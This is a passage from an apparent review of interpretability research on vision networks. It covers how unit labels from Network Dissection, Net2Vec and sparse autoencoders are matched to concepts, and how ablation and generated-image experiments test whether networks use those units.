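Ramaswamy and colleagues advise choosing probe images similar to those the network was trained on. They suggest measuring this similarity by retraining the network's final layer on the probe images to reproduce the network's original predictions. For a network trained on Places365, the retrained layer matched 75.7% of the predictions on ADE20K and 63.7% on PASCAL. The figure was 89.3% for a bird classifier and test images from its own dataset. ADE20K is therefore closer to Places365 than PASCAL is, but still not very close.

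The advice makes sense if the aim is to describe what a unit usually does. A network's units developed in response to its training images, and their behaviour on very different pictures may never matter in practice. Few datasets have both the right images and the right labels, but the segmentation models that La Rosa and Gilpin use solve much of this problem because they can label new photographs from the same source as the training set.

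However, similar images also preserve the coincidences of the training set. If the network learned from airplanes on runways, a matching probe dataset will also show airplanes on runways, so it can't distinguish between the two explanations of unit 435. Resampling doesn't help, because every sample contains the same coincidence, so a label can be stable and still wrong. Yan and colleagues describe a hypothetical X-ray model in which a unit that supposedly represents cloudy areas in the lungs responds instead to markings used by one hospital. Images from another hospital could expose this mistake even if images from the first never did.

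*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) recommends testing on several datasets, based on experiments with that language model. For vision networks, the best choice is probably one set that resembles the training images and another that shows objects outside their usual settings. When two sets give different labels, as ADE20K and PASCAL do for unit 239, a researcher should report both labels and the images that produced them, because reporting only the label from the more familiar dataset would hide the disagreement.

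## Single neurons or learned directions

Most of the experiments so far tested a network's own neurons or channels, one at a time, but a hypothesis function can just as well test a combination of them. At each position of an image, a layer with 256 channels outputs 256 activations, a₁ to a₂₅₆. A direction is a list of 256 weights, and the activation along it is

v₁a₁ + v₂a₂ + … + v₂₅₆a₂₅₆

A single channel is the direction with a weight of 1 on that channel and 0 on all the others. If a layer represents dogs along a direction that mixes 30 channels, each of the 30 may match "dog" poorly. A researcher who tests only single channels could then wrongly conclude that the layer does not represent dogs.

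### Rotating a layer

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, tested whether single units are more meaningful than random directions by looking at the held-out images that most activated each. In a network that recognizes handwritten digits, the top images for one unit shared a rounded lower stroke, and those for one random direction shared a loop at the lower left. They found similar results in AlexNet and concluded that single units are no better than random directions for inspecting a layer. But they judged by eye what the images had in common, and they looked only at the top images.

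Bau and colleagues repeated the comparison with labels. Replacing the channels with random directions should leave the number of matched concepts about the same if concepts lie along most directions, but reduce it if training lines concepts up with single channels.

"Network Dissection" (Bau et al., 2017) replaced the 256 channels in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on scenes with 256 random directions, all of length 1 and at right angles to each other. This multiplies the list of activations a by a random rotation matrix Q, giving new activations r = Qa. The rotation loses no information, because multiplying r by the transpose Qᵀ recovers a. If the next layer first applies Qᵀ, the network gives the same output for every image.

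With only two channels, the effect is easy to follow. Suppose one channel has an activation of 10 on dogs and 0 on cars, and the other has 0 on dogs and 10 on cars. A rotation by 45 degrees can replace them with their sum and their difference, each divided by √2:

| | Dog channel | Car channel | Sum / √2 | Difference / √2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On a dog | 10 | 0 | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| On a car | 0 | 10 | 7.1 | −7.1 |

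The sum no longer distinguishes dogs from cars, although the two new values together still do. With 256 channels, a typical weight is about 1/16, so each new unit receives only a small part of a dog channel's activation, and the other 255 channels can easily outweigh it.

After the rotation, the units matched 80% fewer distinct concepts. Bau and colleagues also tried partial rotations, and the units matched fewer concepts as the rotation grew. This is strong evidence that the channels of this layer are better units than random directions. It doesn't contradict what Szegedy and colleagues saw, since the images that activate a direction most strongly can look alike even when the direction doesn't match any label across a whole dataset.

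However, random directions are a weak comparison. The experiment does not show whether a carefully chosen set of directions would match more concepts than the channels do. It also gives a reason to look for such a set, because a network could represent concepts well in a rotated form that a test of its channels would miss.

Bau and colleagues suspect that batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales each unit's activations during training, makes it easier for a network to rotate its representation as it learns. An AlexNet trained with it was about as accurate as one trained without it (50.5% against 50.0%), but its units matched far fewer concepts.

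### Why the type of layer matters

Godfrey and colleagues offer an explanation for why channels are special. Many layers end with ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero in each channel separately. Suppose two channels have values of 3 and −2, which ReLU turns into 3 and 0. If we rotate the values by 45 degrees before ReLU, they become 3.5 and 0.7. ReLU changes neither, so rotating back gives 3 and −2 instead of 3 and 0. ReLU therefore treats channels differently from mixtures of channels. They proved that the only invertible linear changes a network can undo after ReLU are reordering the channels and multiplying each by a positive number.

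They tested this by repeating the rotation experiment on three networks trained on ImageNet. In an ordinary ResNet-50, rotation reduced the share of units that matched a concept, as it had in AlexNet. It didn't reduce the share in a ResNet-50 without ReLU at the end of its blocks, and it increased the share in ConvNeXt, which also has no ReLU there. Both of these networks had far fewer matching units than the ordinary ResNet-50, whichever directions the researchers used.

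There is good reason to start with single channels in a layer that ends with ReLU, but much less reason elsewhere. The vectors that a vision transformer passes from layer to layer don't go through ReLU or a similar step, so a single entry of such a vector is probably no better a unit to study than any other direction. This may also help explain why ConvNeXt's labels were so unstable when Yan and colleagues resampled the probe dataset.

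### Learning a combination of channels for each concept

Fong and Vedaldi give another reason to doubt that each concept has its own channel: a network may need to represent more concepts than a layer has channels. Bau and colleagues had found some support for this when they tripled the last convolutional layer of AlexNet to 768 channels, which then matched many more concepts at nearly the same accuracy. They also removed the layers that normally follow, which may have contributed to the gain. Widening the layer further to 1,024 or 2,048 channels added few distinct concepts, so a shortage of channels can't be the only limit on how many concepts it matches.

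Fong and Vedaldi's method, Net2Vec, uses labelled masks to learn a weight for every channel. It starts with Network Dissection's activation threshold T_k for each channel k, then predicts whether position p shows the concept:

M(x, p) = σ( Σ w_k · [A_k(x, p) > T_k] )

The bracket is 1 if channel k is active at that position and 0 otherwise, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns the sum into a number between 0 and 1. A position counts as showing the concept if the result is above ½, which happens when the active channels' weights add up to more than 0. Suppose the weights for "dog" are 2 for a muzzle channel, 1 for a fur channel and −1.5 for a grass channel. A dog's back activates only the fur channel, so the sum is 1 and the position counts as dog, although the muzzle channel alone would not have detected it.

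On held-out images, the combinations had higher average IoUs than the best single channels. The advantage began in the first layer, and for some colours the combination scored up to four times as high. In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, average scores peaked at 8 channels for materials and parts, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. Scores for materials and parts fell with more channels, perhaps because the extra weights overfitted the training images. Many channels also helped represent several concepts. *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* later used a version of Net2Vec limited to 16 channels.

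Net2Vec is closer to training a probe than to testing an existing unit, so its higher scores don't show that the network itself combines channels the way the learned direction does. It learns and scores its masks only on images that contain the concept, so a direction for "dog" can also respond to cats in other images without lowering its score.

### Sparse autoencoders

Net2Vec can find a direction only for a concept that someone has already labelled. A sparse autoencoder finds directions without labels, and researchers can compare them with labels afterwards. It takes a list of activations x from one layer and passes it through two steps:

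z = f(W_encᵀ(x − b))

x̂ = W_decᵀz + b

The encoder computes z, a list of latents, most of which the function f sets to zero. The decoder computes x̂, an approximation of x, from the few latents that remain active. Training adjusts the weight matrices W_enc and W_dec and the offset b to make x̂ as close to x as possible while keeping few latents active. In one common variant, TopK, f keeps only the K largest values.

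The latents usually outnumber the neurons. Mencattini and colleagues, for example, used 3,072 latents for a layer with 768 activations per patch, but aimed for only 16 active latents on each patch. The idea is that a layer can represent more concepts than it has neurons if only a few concepts are present at a time. The concepts would then have to share neurons, making the neurons polysemantic, and the autoencoder is meant to separate the concepts.

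The autoencoder is trained without the labels, so a latent, like a channel, is already fixed when it is tested. But the training doesn't reward agreement with human categories, so one concept may split across several latents, a general latent may fail to activate on cases that a more specific one covers, and concepts that often appear together may merge into one latent.

### Matching latents to objects and bird features

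Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, measured how well latents match human labels. They trained four types of sparse autoencoder, with 128 to 4,096 latents, on activations from CLIP and DINOv2. The labels were COCO's 80 object categories and 312 bird attributes from the CUB dataset, such as a striped belly or a cone-shaped bill. They used only the class token, so each latent has one value per image.

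A latent counts as active if its value is above zero. The simplest match for a concept is the latent with the highest F1, but if a concept has split, no single latent will score well. Klotz and colleagues therefore match each concept to a small group of latents, which counts as active when any of its members is. They build the group greedily:

1. Pick the latent that best fits the images labelled with the concept.
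2. Remove the labelled images that this latent covers.
3. Pick the latent that best fits the remaining labelled images and add it to the group.
4. Repeat until a new latent no longer raises the group's F1 or the group reaches its maximum size, normally three.

The choice of score in steps 1 and 3 matters. Compared with F1, a variant called F0.5 puts more weight on avoiding images without the concept. In this invented example, ten images show a horse:

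| Latent | Active on horse images | Active on other images | F1 | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| B | the remaining 4 | 1 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| C | 9 | 4 | 0.78 | 0.73 |

Choosing by F1 selects C first and keeps its four false alarms. Choosing by F0.5 selects A, then B, which together cover all ten horses with one false alarm, for an F1 of 0.95. In the experiments, groups of up to three latents matched the labels better than single latents for every type of autoencoder, and choosing by F0.5 usually worked best.

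When Klotz and colleagues allowed groups of up to 20 latents from one autoencoder to match each attribute, half of the bird attributes needed five or fewer. They warn that a group of more than ten is hard to interpret and suggests that the autoencoder has not learned the attribute properly. Adding latents to a group can also raise its score by chance, as with the OR formulas of Mu and Andreas.

A larger autoencoder also has more latents to choose from. Klotz and colleagues measured this effect with untrained autoencoders, whose random weights gave matching scores that rose steadily with size. They therefore subtracted the untrained score from the trained one. For one type of autoencoder on COCO, with groups of up to ten latents, the score after subtraction was 0.34 with 256 latents and 0.40 with 2,048. Joining the ten latents with the best individual F1 scores gave 0.08 and 0.16 at those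 sizes.

Untrained autoencoders are a useful control for other measures too. One widely used score measures how similar a latent's most activating images are to each other. Trained autoencoders, untrained autoencoders and random activity all got similar scores, so a high score is poor evidence that a latent has a clear meaning.

### Removing the object from the picture

Subtracting the untrained score corrects for chance matches, but not for objects that usually appear in the same surroundings. Klotz and colleagues show a latent that matched COCO's "sports ball" category. The four images that activated it most were all about tennis, but one had no visible ball, so the latent may respond to tennis in general.

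To test for this, they made pairs of pictures that differ in one object. For each COCO picture, they chose the category with the fewest objects and used an image-editing model to remove every instance of it without changing the rest. The model often failed in busy scenes, usually by leaving part of the object behind. The researchers kept 2,534 of 9,000 pairs, all checked by hand, covering 79 of the 80 categories. They also made 2,933 pairs of bird pictures that differ in one attribute, such as a plain or spotted breast. They did not check all of these by hand, and about 10% of the unchecked pairs may be faulty.

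The removal score is the share of pairs in which the matched latents become inactive after the edit, minus the share in which they become active. A latent that depends on the ball should become inactive when the ball is removed, while one that depends on the court and the rackets should stay active. For the birds, the score also counts whether latents matched to the new attribute become active.

With CLIP's activations on COCO, matching improved as the autoencoders grew, then levelled off at around 512 to 1,024 latents. For three of the four autoencoder types, the response to removal improved up to about the same size and then declined, though one declined only at 4,096 latents. For the fourth type, Matryoshka, which learns nested sets of latents, the response kept improving up to 2,048 latents but was lower overall than for the other types.

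Klotz and colleagues also compared the two scores across all autoencoder types and sizes. On the birds, autoencoders that matched the labels better also tended to respond better to the edits. On COCO, the correlation was close to zero for groups of latents and negative for single latents. A researcher who chose the COCO autoencoder whose latents best matched the labels could therefore easily end up with one that responds poorly when the objects disappear.

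A larger autoencoder may have more latents for particular settings, such as tennis matches or kitchens. The search would then be more likely to find one that fits the labels because of the setting. The experiment doesn't test this explanation, though, and with DINOv2's activations, removal scores on COCO fell only slightly at the largest sizes. Overfitting may also have contributed on the much smaller bird dataset, where two types of autoencoder became worse at rebuilding held-out activations as they grew.

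The edits sometimes affect more than their target. Groups of latents matched to objects that the edit was supposed to leave alone still switched on or off in 12% of cases, and those matched to untouched bird attributes did so in 21%. Klotz and colleagues consider these figures low. They are low enough to rule out latents switching at random, but 21% is a lot of unintended change for a test of one attribute at a time.

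### Latents that cover only pieces of an object

Mencattini and colleagues used the patch labels of ADE20K and COCO-Stuff to test whether latents cover whole objects. They found that latents often fail to activate on some patches inside the region they should cover, and that different latents activate on neighbouring patches of the same object.

They trace this partly to the training loss for sparse autoencoders, which treats every patch separately, so shuffling the patches of an image wouldn't change it. The loss therefore doesn't reward an autoencoder for using the same latent across a whole ceiling. In real images, neighbouring patches usually show the same thing, and DINOv2's activations reflect this.

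Their alternative, Spatial-SAE, has two sets of latents. One set describes what a patch shares with its surroundings, and the encoder estimates it from the neighbouring patches without using the patch itself. The other describes what remains, such as an edge or a small object. The training loss penalises the shared latents for changing between neighbouring patches and the local ones for staying the same. In the TopK version, 14 of the 16 active latents on each patch are shared and 2 are local.

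To score an autoencoder, Mencattini and colleagues took the latent with the highest F1 for each class and divided its F1 by that of a linear probe trained on the same activations. They included only classes for which the probe's F1 was above 0.6, so that an autoencoder would not score lower because the network lacked the information. The table gives this normalised F1, as a percentage, for TopK autoencoders on ADE20K, and the share of variation in DINOv2's activations that each autoencoder reproduced.

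| Active latents per patch | Standard: normalised F1 | Standard: variation reproduced | Spatial-SAE: normalised F1 | Spatial-SAE: variation reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 58.0 | 61.1 | 67.0 | 45.1 |
| 16 | 57.5 | 70.4 | 65.4 | 52.4 |
| 64 | 52.6 | 83.3 | 61.0 | 61.1 |
| 256 | 48.0 | 91.2 | 57.3 | 69.1 |

With 16 active latents, the standard autoencoder's best latent for a class reached 57.5% of the probe's score on average, compared with 65.4% for Spatial-SAE. Among pairs of patches the same distance apart, the two patches' latents were more similar when both patches lay in the same labelled region than when they lay in different ones. The difference in similarity was 0.155 with the standard autoencoder and 0.259 with Spatial-SAE.

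Spatial-SAE's settings were chosen using its scores on ADE20K, which could have inflated the gain there. But with the same settings on COCO-Stuff, normalised F1 rose by 1.4 to 7.1 points across four types of autoencoder.

In both normalised F1 columns, the match with human classes gets worse as the autoencoder reproduces more of the network's activity. Spatial-SAE matches the classes better but, with 16 active latents, misses nearly half of the variation. Mencattini and colleagues found that its extra losses are largest for fine detail that changes from patch to patch, and they argue that these losses are acceptable because concepts mostly cover larger regions. Their argument is reasonable for ceilings and lawns, but less so for a distant bird or a thin pole.

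Liao, Yang and Wei (2026), in *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*, report a similar gain without a visible loss of accuracy. Using the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B, they divided each image into regions by grouping nearby patches that the model's attention linked strongly, then penalised latents for spreading over several regions. In layer 15, the average IoU between a latent and its best region rose from 0.516 to 0.594, and the autoencoder still reproduced over 99% of the variation. But because these regions come from the model and are the same kind that training rewarded, the result shows that the penalty worked without showing that the latents match human categories any better.

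### Are the latents wrong, or the categories?

When a latent matches no category well, the autoencoder may have failed to isolate something the network represents. Alternatively, the latent may be accurate, and the human categories may not match the distinctions the network makes.

There is good evidence that the autoencoders partly cause the poor match. When Mencattini and colleagues changed only the autoencoder, keeping the network and the labels the same, the match improved. They also tested both methods on artificial data with known concepts, where the categories are right by construction. In all 300 comparisons between TopK autoencoders, Spatial-SAE recovered the concepts better. They designed the data to contain the spatial structure their method assumes, so the margin may not carry over to real images, but the result does confirm that standard autoencoders can miss concepts that are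 present in the data.

The linear probes support the same conclusion. In experiments by Klotz and colleagues, the probes predicted bird attributes far better than the matched latents did, so the network had information that the autoencoders failed to separate. But accurate probes don't show that the network represents each attribute as a single feature.

The categories are also partly at fault. One group of latents matched the attribute "orange upperparts", but three of the four birds that activated it most had orange underparts instead. This group is a poor detector of orange upperparts but may be an excellent detector of orange birds. Similarly, a "yellow" latent could help to represent a yellow head, crown and throat without matching any of the three attributes on its own. In another case, the latents responded to a striped breast that the annotators had wrongly left unlabelled.

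The number of categories also limits what a matching score can show. If each of COCO's 80 categories gets at most three latents, the score covers at most 240 of the 4,096 latents in the largest autoencoder, or 6%. Klotz and colleagues suspect that some of the others, which the score doesn't measure, represent backgrounds or simple visual patterns that matter to the network.

Pictures that separate the two explanations can help settle which one applies to a particular latent, as with runways and airplanes. If the "sports ball" latent is active on tennis courts without a ball and inactive on football pitches with one, the category doesn't match what the latent responds to. But if a latent is active on some horses and not on others, and nobody can find a property that distinguishes the two groups in new pictures, the autoencoder has more likely split the concept in an arbitrary place.

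## Whether the network uses the units that match

A high IoU doesn't show that the network uses a unit. A unit could be active on every dog and on nothing else, and still have no effect on the network's answers if every unit in the next layer gives its output a weight of zero.

### From a match to a role

Anyone who says that a scene classifier uses its snow unit to recognise ski resorts is making four claims:

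1. The unit's activity agrees with the labels for snow.
2. Later layers depend on the unit's output, so changing it can change the network's answers.
3. The effect is the expected one. Without the unit, the network recognises fewer ski resorts, while scenes that have nothing to do with snow hardly suffer.
4. The unit has this effect because it responds to snow, and not because of something else that activates it.

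IoU and the other scores measure only how well a unit's activity agrees with the labels. Even whether the unit raises or lowers the score of an answer has to be tested separately. Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, estimated how much each channel of a ResNet-50 raised or lowered the score of the network's top answer on 50,000 images. They found effects in both directions, so a highly active channel can make the network less likely to give that answer.

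In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, Timo Freiesleben bases an objection on this gap. He says that part of a model represents a concept only if it is active when the concept is present and removing or changing it removes or changes the concept's role in the model's predictions. Network Dissection tests only the first condition. Freiesleben also finds the later ablation results unconvincing, because removing a unit reduced performance on individual classes by only about 8% on average. Up to 37 units in a ResNet matched "airplane", and he expects that removing all 37 would barely affect how well the network recognises airplanes. He would accept that a network represents concepts in single units if its units matched the concepts and removing them destroyed the concepts' role in its predictions.

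The objection is right about what a match can establish. The prediction about the 37 units is less certain, because Freiesleben infers it from the effects of removing units one at a time, and removing several together can do much more damage.

### Removing units from a scene classifier

Bau and colleagues tested this in VGG-16, the scene classifier that contains the airplane unit. They set a unit's output to zero without retraining or otherwise changing the network. They then measured how well the network could tell one kind of scene from all the others, using balanced accuracy, on which guessing scores 50%.

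Of the 512 units in the last convolutional layer, the four whose removal, one at a time, most damaged the network's ability to recognize ski resorts were labelled snow, mountain, house and tree.

| Units removed | Accuracy on ski resorts | Accuracy over all 365 scenes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important | 64.0% | not reported |
| 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

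Removing units reduces the network's recognition of ski resorts by more than the drop in these balanced scores. If the network almost never mistakes another scene for a ski resort, a score of 81.4% means that it recognises about 63% of ski resorts. On the same assumption, it would recognise 28% after losing four units and 7% after losing 20.

The researchers ranked the units on training images and measured the loss of accuracy on separate validation images, so the result does not come from picking units that happened to matter for those images. It also holds for other scenes. On average, removing the 20 most important units for a class reduced accuracy on that class to 53.0%, while removing the other 492 reduced it by 3.6%.

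The 20 units also help the network recognize scenes other than ski resorts. Losing one of 365 classes completely would lower overall accuracy by at most 0.27 points, so more than half of the drop from 53.3% to 52.6% must have come from other scenes. This makes sense if the units respond to things like snow and trees, which many scenes share.

### Importance first, labels second

Bau and colleagues chose the units by importance and read their labels afterwards, so the labels did not influence the choice. The experiment is good evidence that the network depends on a small set of units for each kind of scene. It also shows that some of these units have labels that make sense for the scene.

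Choosing units by importance and then checking their labels can't show that a unit with a good match is likely to be important. The layer might contain ten more snow units that make no difference to recognising ski resorts, and this search would never find them. Sensible labels are also weak evidence, because many others, such as "sky", "person" or "fence", would have suited a ski resort too. The labels don't explain the damage from ablation either, since ablation removes all of a unit's activity, including any unrelated to snow.

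In a stricter experiment, a researcher would pick the units with the highest IoU for "snow", write down which scenes the network should recognize less accurately without them, and then remove them. For comparison, the researcher would also remove equally active units with unrelated labels.

Bau and colleagues found that, across the whole layer, units that were among the four most important for many classes had higher IoUs than units that were important for one class or none. This is evidence that the matches are relevant to the network, but it doesn't show that snow units matter for snowy scenes in particular.

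In another test, the researchers made tiny changes to 1,000 images that caused the network to give wrong answers. When it misclassified a ski resort as a bedroom, activity fell in the units for snow, mountains, houses and trees, and rose in units for beds, heads and sofas. Across all the images, the units whose activity changed most were those important for the original class and the wrong one. However, an algorithm had designed the changes to alter the network's answer, so they would have affected influential units whatever their labels.

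### Trees and doors in an image generator

Bau and colleagues used labels to choose which units to remove from a network that generates pictures of churches. They ranked the 512 units of an early layer by their IoU with the trees in the finished pictures, then removed the 20 best matches. This erased 53.3% of the tree pixels across 10,000 pictures. Buildings stayed the same, and where a tree disappeared, the generator filled in the walls and windows behind it.

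This is much stronger evidence of a role than the ski-resort result, because the match predicted what would happen. But nearly half of the tree pixels remained, so other units must also help produce trees.

The researchers also tried adding doors by forcing the 20 units that best matched doors to a high activation at one position at a time. This often produced a door of a suitable size and style on a building, most easily where there was already a window, but almost never produced one in the sky or on a tree. High activity in these units is therefore not enough to produce a door, because the output of later layers also depends on the surroundings. "Door unit" is a fair description of what the units usually contribute, but it leaves out this dependence on context.

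Freiesleben considers this kind of experiment a strong step in the right direction. The result doesn't transfer directly to classifiers, because a generator's units are active before the picture exists, so they help produce trees rather than detect them.

### Are selective units more important?

Results from classifiers seemed to point the other way. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested whether units that respond mainly to one class matter more than units that respond to many. They measured this preference with a selectivity index:

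selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the unit's highest mean activation on any single class, and μ_rest is its mean activation on all other classes. A unit that averages 6 on cats and 2 on everything else has a selectivity of 4/8 = 0.5. The index is 1 for a unit that is active on only one class and 0 for a unit that responds equally to all classes.

Morcos and colleagues removed units one at a time from three networks and measured the change in loss, a measure of error, over the whole test set. In a small network for handwritten digits, a unit's selectivity had almost no correlation with the increase in loss when it was removed (0.095). In a network for CIFAR-10, small photographs in ten classes, the correlation was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less damage. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, removing selective units did no more damage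 than removing other units. The researchers concluded that studying highly selective units may be misleading, and that such units may even harm a network's performance.

They also warned that they had tested selectivity for classes, not features such as snow or wheels. Their result therefore doesn't apply directly to units that match labelled concepts.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues replied in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) by measuring the drop in accuracy for each class separately. When they removed a unit that responded to beds from an AlexNet trained on scenes, overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23% for youth hostels and 15% for bedrooms. Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls reduced accuracy on the "waterfall" class by 50%. More than half of the 256 units in the last convolutional layer each caused a drop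 of over 10% in at least one class when removed, although none reduced overall accuracy by as much as 1%.

Choosing the worst of 365 classes exaggerates the damage somewhat, because accuracy on some classes will drop slightly by chance. To control for this, Zhou and colleagues rotated the layer, as in the earlier test of random directions, and removed the resulting directions one at a time. The worst-hit class lost less accuracy than when they removed real units.

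### How both results can be right

Overall accuracy gives each class very little weight when there are hundreds of them. Here are two invented units in a network with 365 classes:

| Unit | Loss on its worst class | Loss on every other class | Overall loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterfall unit | 50 points | 0 | 0.14 points |
| General texture unit | 0.3 points | 0.3 points | 0.3 points |

The texture unit is twice as important as the waterfall unit when measured by overall accuracy, but the waterfall unit matters far more for explaining how the network recognises waterfalls. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) reports finding units of both kinds, and others that were not important at all.

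In their own data, Zhou and colleagues confirmed that removing more selective units reduced overall accuracy less, but they found that it reduced accuracy more for the worst-hit class. A unit's best IoU with a concept also predicted the loss for that class, though less strongly than selectivity did. The weaker relationship is plausible because a concept such as "bed" is relevant to several classes, so removing the unit spreads the loss across them.

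Averaging explains the ImageNet result better than the CIFAR-10 result. With only ten classes, a loss of 50 points on one class would lower overall accuracy by 5 points, which would be easy to detect. Morcos and colleagues found that most of the negative correlation in the CIFAR-10 network came from its early layers and that later layers showed no relationship. Zhou and colleagues didn't test networks with so few classes, so their reply doesn't settle this part of the disagreement.

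They did run the most direct test of whether labels can predict a unit's role. Using units from the last convolutional layer of three AlexNets, they trained a simple classifier to predict, from a unit's IoU with every concept, which scene's classification would worsen most if the unit were removed. The predictions were right for 38.67% of the units in two other AlexNets. Picking one of the 365 scenes at random would be right 0.3% of the time, although guessing would be easier if a few scenes were often the worst affected. The matches therefore contain information about what the units do, at least in this network. But the prediction was wrong for about six units in ten, so a label is a poor substitute for ablating the unit.

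*Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes experiments that penalised class selectivity during training. The resulting networks performed well without selective units, and in some cases selectivity had been making performance worse. These experiments don't rule out that a network which has developed a waterfall unit uses it.

### Why removing a unit can mislead

Ablating a unit may not reveal its role if other units do the same job. Suppose two snow units each add 6 to the score for "ski resort", and the network needs a score of at least 5 to give that answer. Removing either unit leaves the answer unchanged, but removing both changes it. A researcher who tested them one at a time would conclude that neither matters. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) gives this redundancy as a reason to distrust single-unit ablations.

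Zhou and colleagues removed groups of the units that mattered most to a class's accuracy. Removing five lowered that accuracy by an average of 28%, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40%. Removing the same number of random units had almost no effect.

Ablating a unit can also exaggerate its role, because setting its output to zero may give later layers an input unlike any they received in training. *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (2024) separates two sources of damage, the loss of the information the unit provided and the noise added by the unusual value.

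In *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers*, Parodi, Matelsky and Segado (2026) show how large the second effect can be. They studied register tokens, extra vectors that some vision transformers carry alongside the patches. In the small version of DINOv3, they replaced the registers after every layer and measured how well simple classifiers trained on the network's output could still name and outline objects.

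| Registers replaced with | Naming the object | Outlining objects |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original values) | 62.0% | 78.5% |
| Zeros | 25.4% | 47.6% |
| Their average values | 62.1% | 78.6% |
| Random noise with a similar distribution | 62.0% | 78.6% |
| Registers from other images | 62.0% | 78.6% |

Registers from a different image work just as well as the original ones, so the registers only have to hold plausible values for these tasks. Zeroing alone would have suggested that they hold essential information about each image. Replacing the class token with its average, however, was as damaging as zeroing it, and accuracy fell to 0.1%, which shows that the check can detect dependence on content.

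Setting a unit to zero is safer in a layer that ends with ReLU, where many units output exactly zero on many images. Morcos and colleagues found that setting units to zero did less damage to their CIFAR-10 network than setting them to their average output. VGG-16 also uses ReLU, so unnatural inputs are probably not the main reason for the ski-resort result. Zero means that a sparse autoencoder latent is inactive, but it may be an unusual value for an entry in a transformer's vectors.

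*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) proposes, as a general solution, replacing a unit's output with the constant that does the least damage. Any harm that remains can't come from a badly chosen constant. Researchers find the constant by gradient descent, which takes more work than using zero or the unit's average output.

### Which part of the activity matters

Even a careful ablation removes all of a unit's activity, while the unit's label may describe only its strongest activations. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, removed each channel of a ResNet-50 in turn and added up the changes in accuracy and loss over ImageNet's validation images. On average, the 0.2% of images that activated a channel most strongly accounted for only 1.5% of its total effect. The top 10% accounted for 31%, and the top half for 77%.

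The 0.2% of images that activate a unit most strongly still have nearly eight times the effect of an average image. The total also includes many small changes in loss that may never change an answer. But if a label describes only a unit's highest activations, most of the effect of removing the unit may come from activity that the label doesn't cover. One unit in a late layer of this network responds to snow and skiing at its highest activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones. If removing it made the network worse at recognising huskies, the label "snow" would suggest the wrong explanation.

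Oikarinen and Weng propose a test that connects the label to the effect. Instead of removing the unit, they replace its activations with values predicted from its description. With a hypothesis function, this could mean one value where h is 1 and another where h is 0. The score is

1 − Σ |L_label − L| / Σ |L_mean − L|

where L is the network's original loss on an image, L_label is the loss with the predicted activations, and L_mean is the loss when the unit always outputs its average. If replacing a unit with its average changes the loss by a total of 100, and using the predicted activations changes it by 70, the score is 0.3. A perfect description scores 1. This test could detect the problem with the snow unit, because activations based on snow alone would not reproduce its effect on pictures of dogs.

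### Testing labels with generated pictures

In *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026) use generated images to test what units respond to. They begin with units whose strongest responses stand out clearly from their typical ones. They sort each unit's 20 most activating images into groups and use CLIP to propose labels for each group. They then generate new pictures of each label with a text-to-image model and count how many activate the unit more strongly than 99% of ordinary images do. For one unit, 98% of the pictures of "curly dense coat" met this threshold, but only 26% of the pictures of "small round beards" did.

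In the second-to-last layer of a ResNet-50, their labels had an average success rate of 86.29%, compared with 57.91% for CLIP-Dissect and 45.01% for Network Dissection. But their method discards labels with below-average success before averaging, which guarantees a higher score. Without this step, the average was 72.87%, still a clear lead, although skipping units with no clear preference may account for some of it.

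The test can expose a label that fits only by coincidence in the original photographs. Like the earlier test by Kopf and colleagues, which also used generated images, it can't expose a label that is too narrow. Because it changes only the picture, it tests whether the label matches the unit's responses, not how the network uses the unit. To study that use, Ji and colleagues removed individual units. Removing one that responds to cats' eyes mainly reduced accuracy for members of the cat family. This result fits the label well, but a few examples aren't enough to establish how often labels that pass the picture test also predict the effect of removing a unit.

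Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) changed the network's activity directly in *From Activation to Intervention*. They trained sparse autoencoders on two vision transformers, DINOv3 and SigLIP 2, then weakened or strengthened one latent at a time in the patches where it was most active. A separate decoder turned the altered activity back into a picture. The photographs that most activated one latent suggested that it responded to pale tail feathers, but it could also have been responding to the bird's pose or to flight. Strengthening the latent turned the tail bright white in the decoded picture, which favoured colour over pose or flight.

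To measure whether such pictures help, the researchers gave a language model evidence about a latent and asked which of two new photographs would activate the latent more. Guessing would be right half the time. They tested 1,000 latents for each combination of dataset and transformer, with five pairs of photographs per latent.

| Evidence | Birds (NABirds), DINOv3 | Cars, SigLIP 2 | ImageNet, DINOv3 |
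|---|---|---|---|
| Most activating images | 66.3% | 65.5% | 74.7% |
| Most and least activating images | 73.0% | 69.4% | 76.9% |
| Both, plus altered pictures | 74.8% | 71.0% | 76.2% |

The altered pictures improved on the other evidence in seven of eight combinations, but by less than two points each time. Adding the least activating images usually helped much more. IoU was a poor guide to the quality of the evidence. In a smaller test on birds, written descriptions based on four kinds of evidence had IoUs between 0.232 and 0.248, while the accuracy of predictions from those descriptions ranged from 62.9% to 67.3%.

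The edits were also unreliable. When Gu and colleagues passed the altered pictures back through the transformer, the latent had changed in the intended direction in only 64.4% of cases. The figure was 87.0% for latents of the class token, which they changed indirectly through groups of patch latents. A visible change in a picture may therefore come partly from the decoder or other latents.

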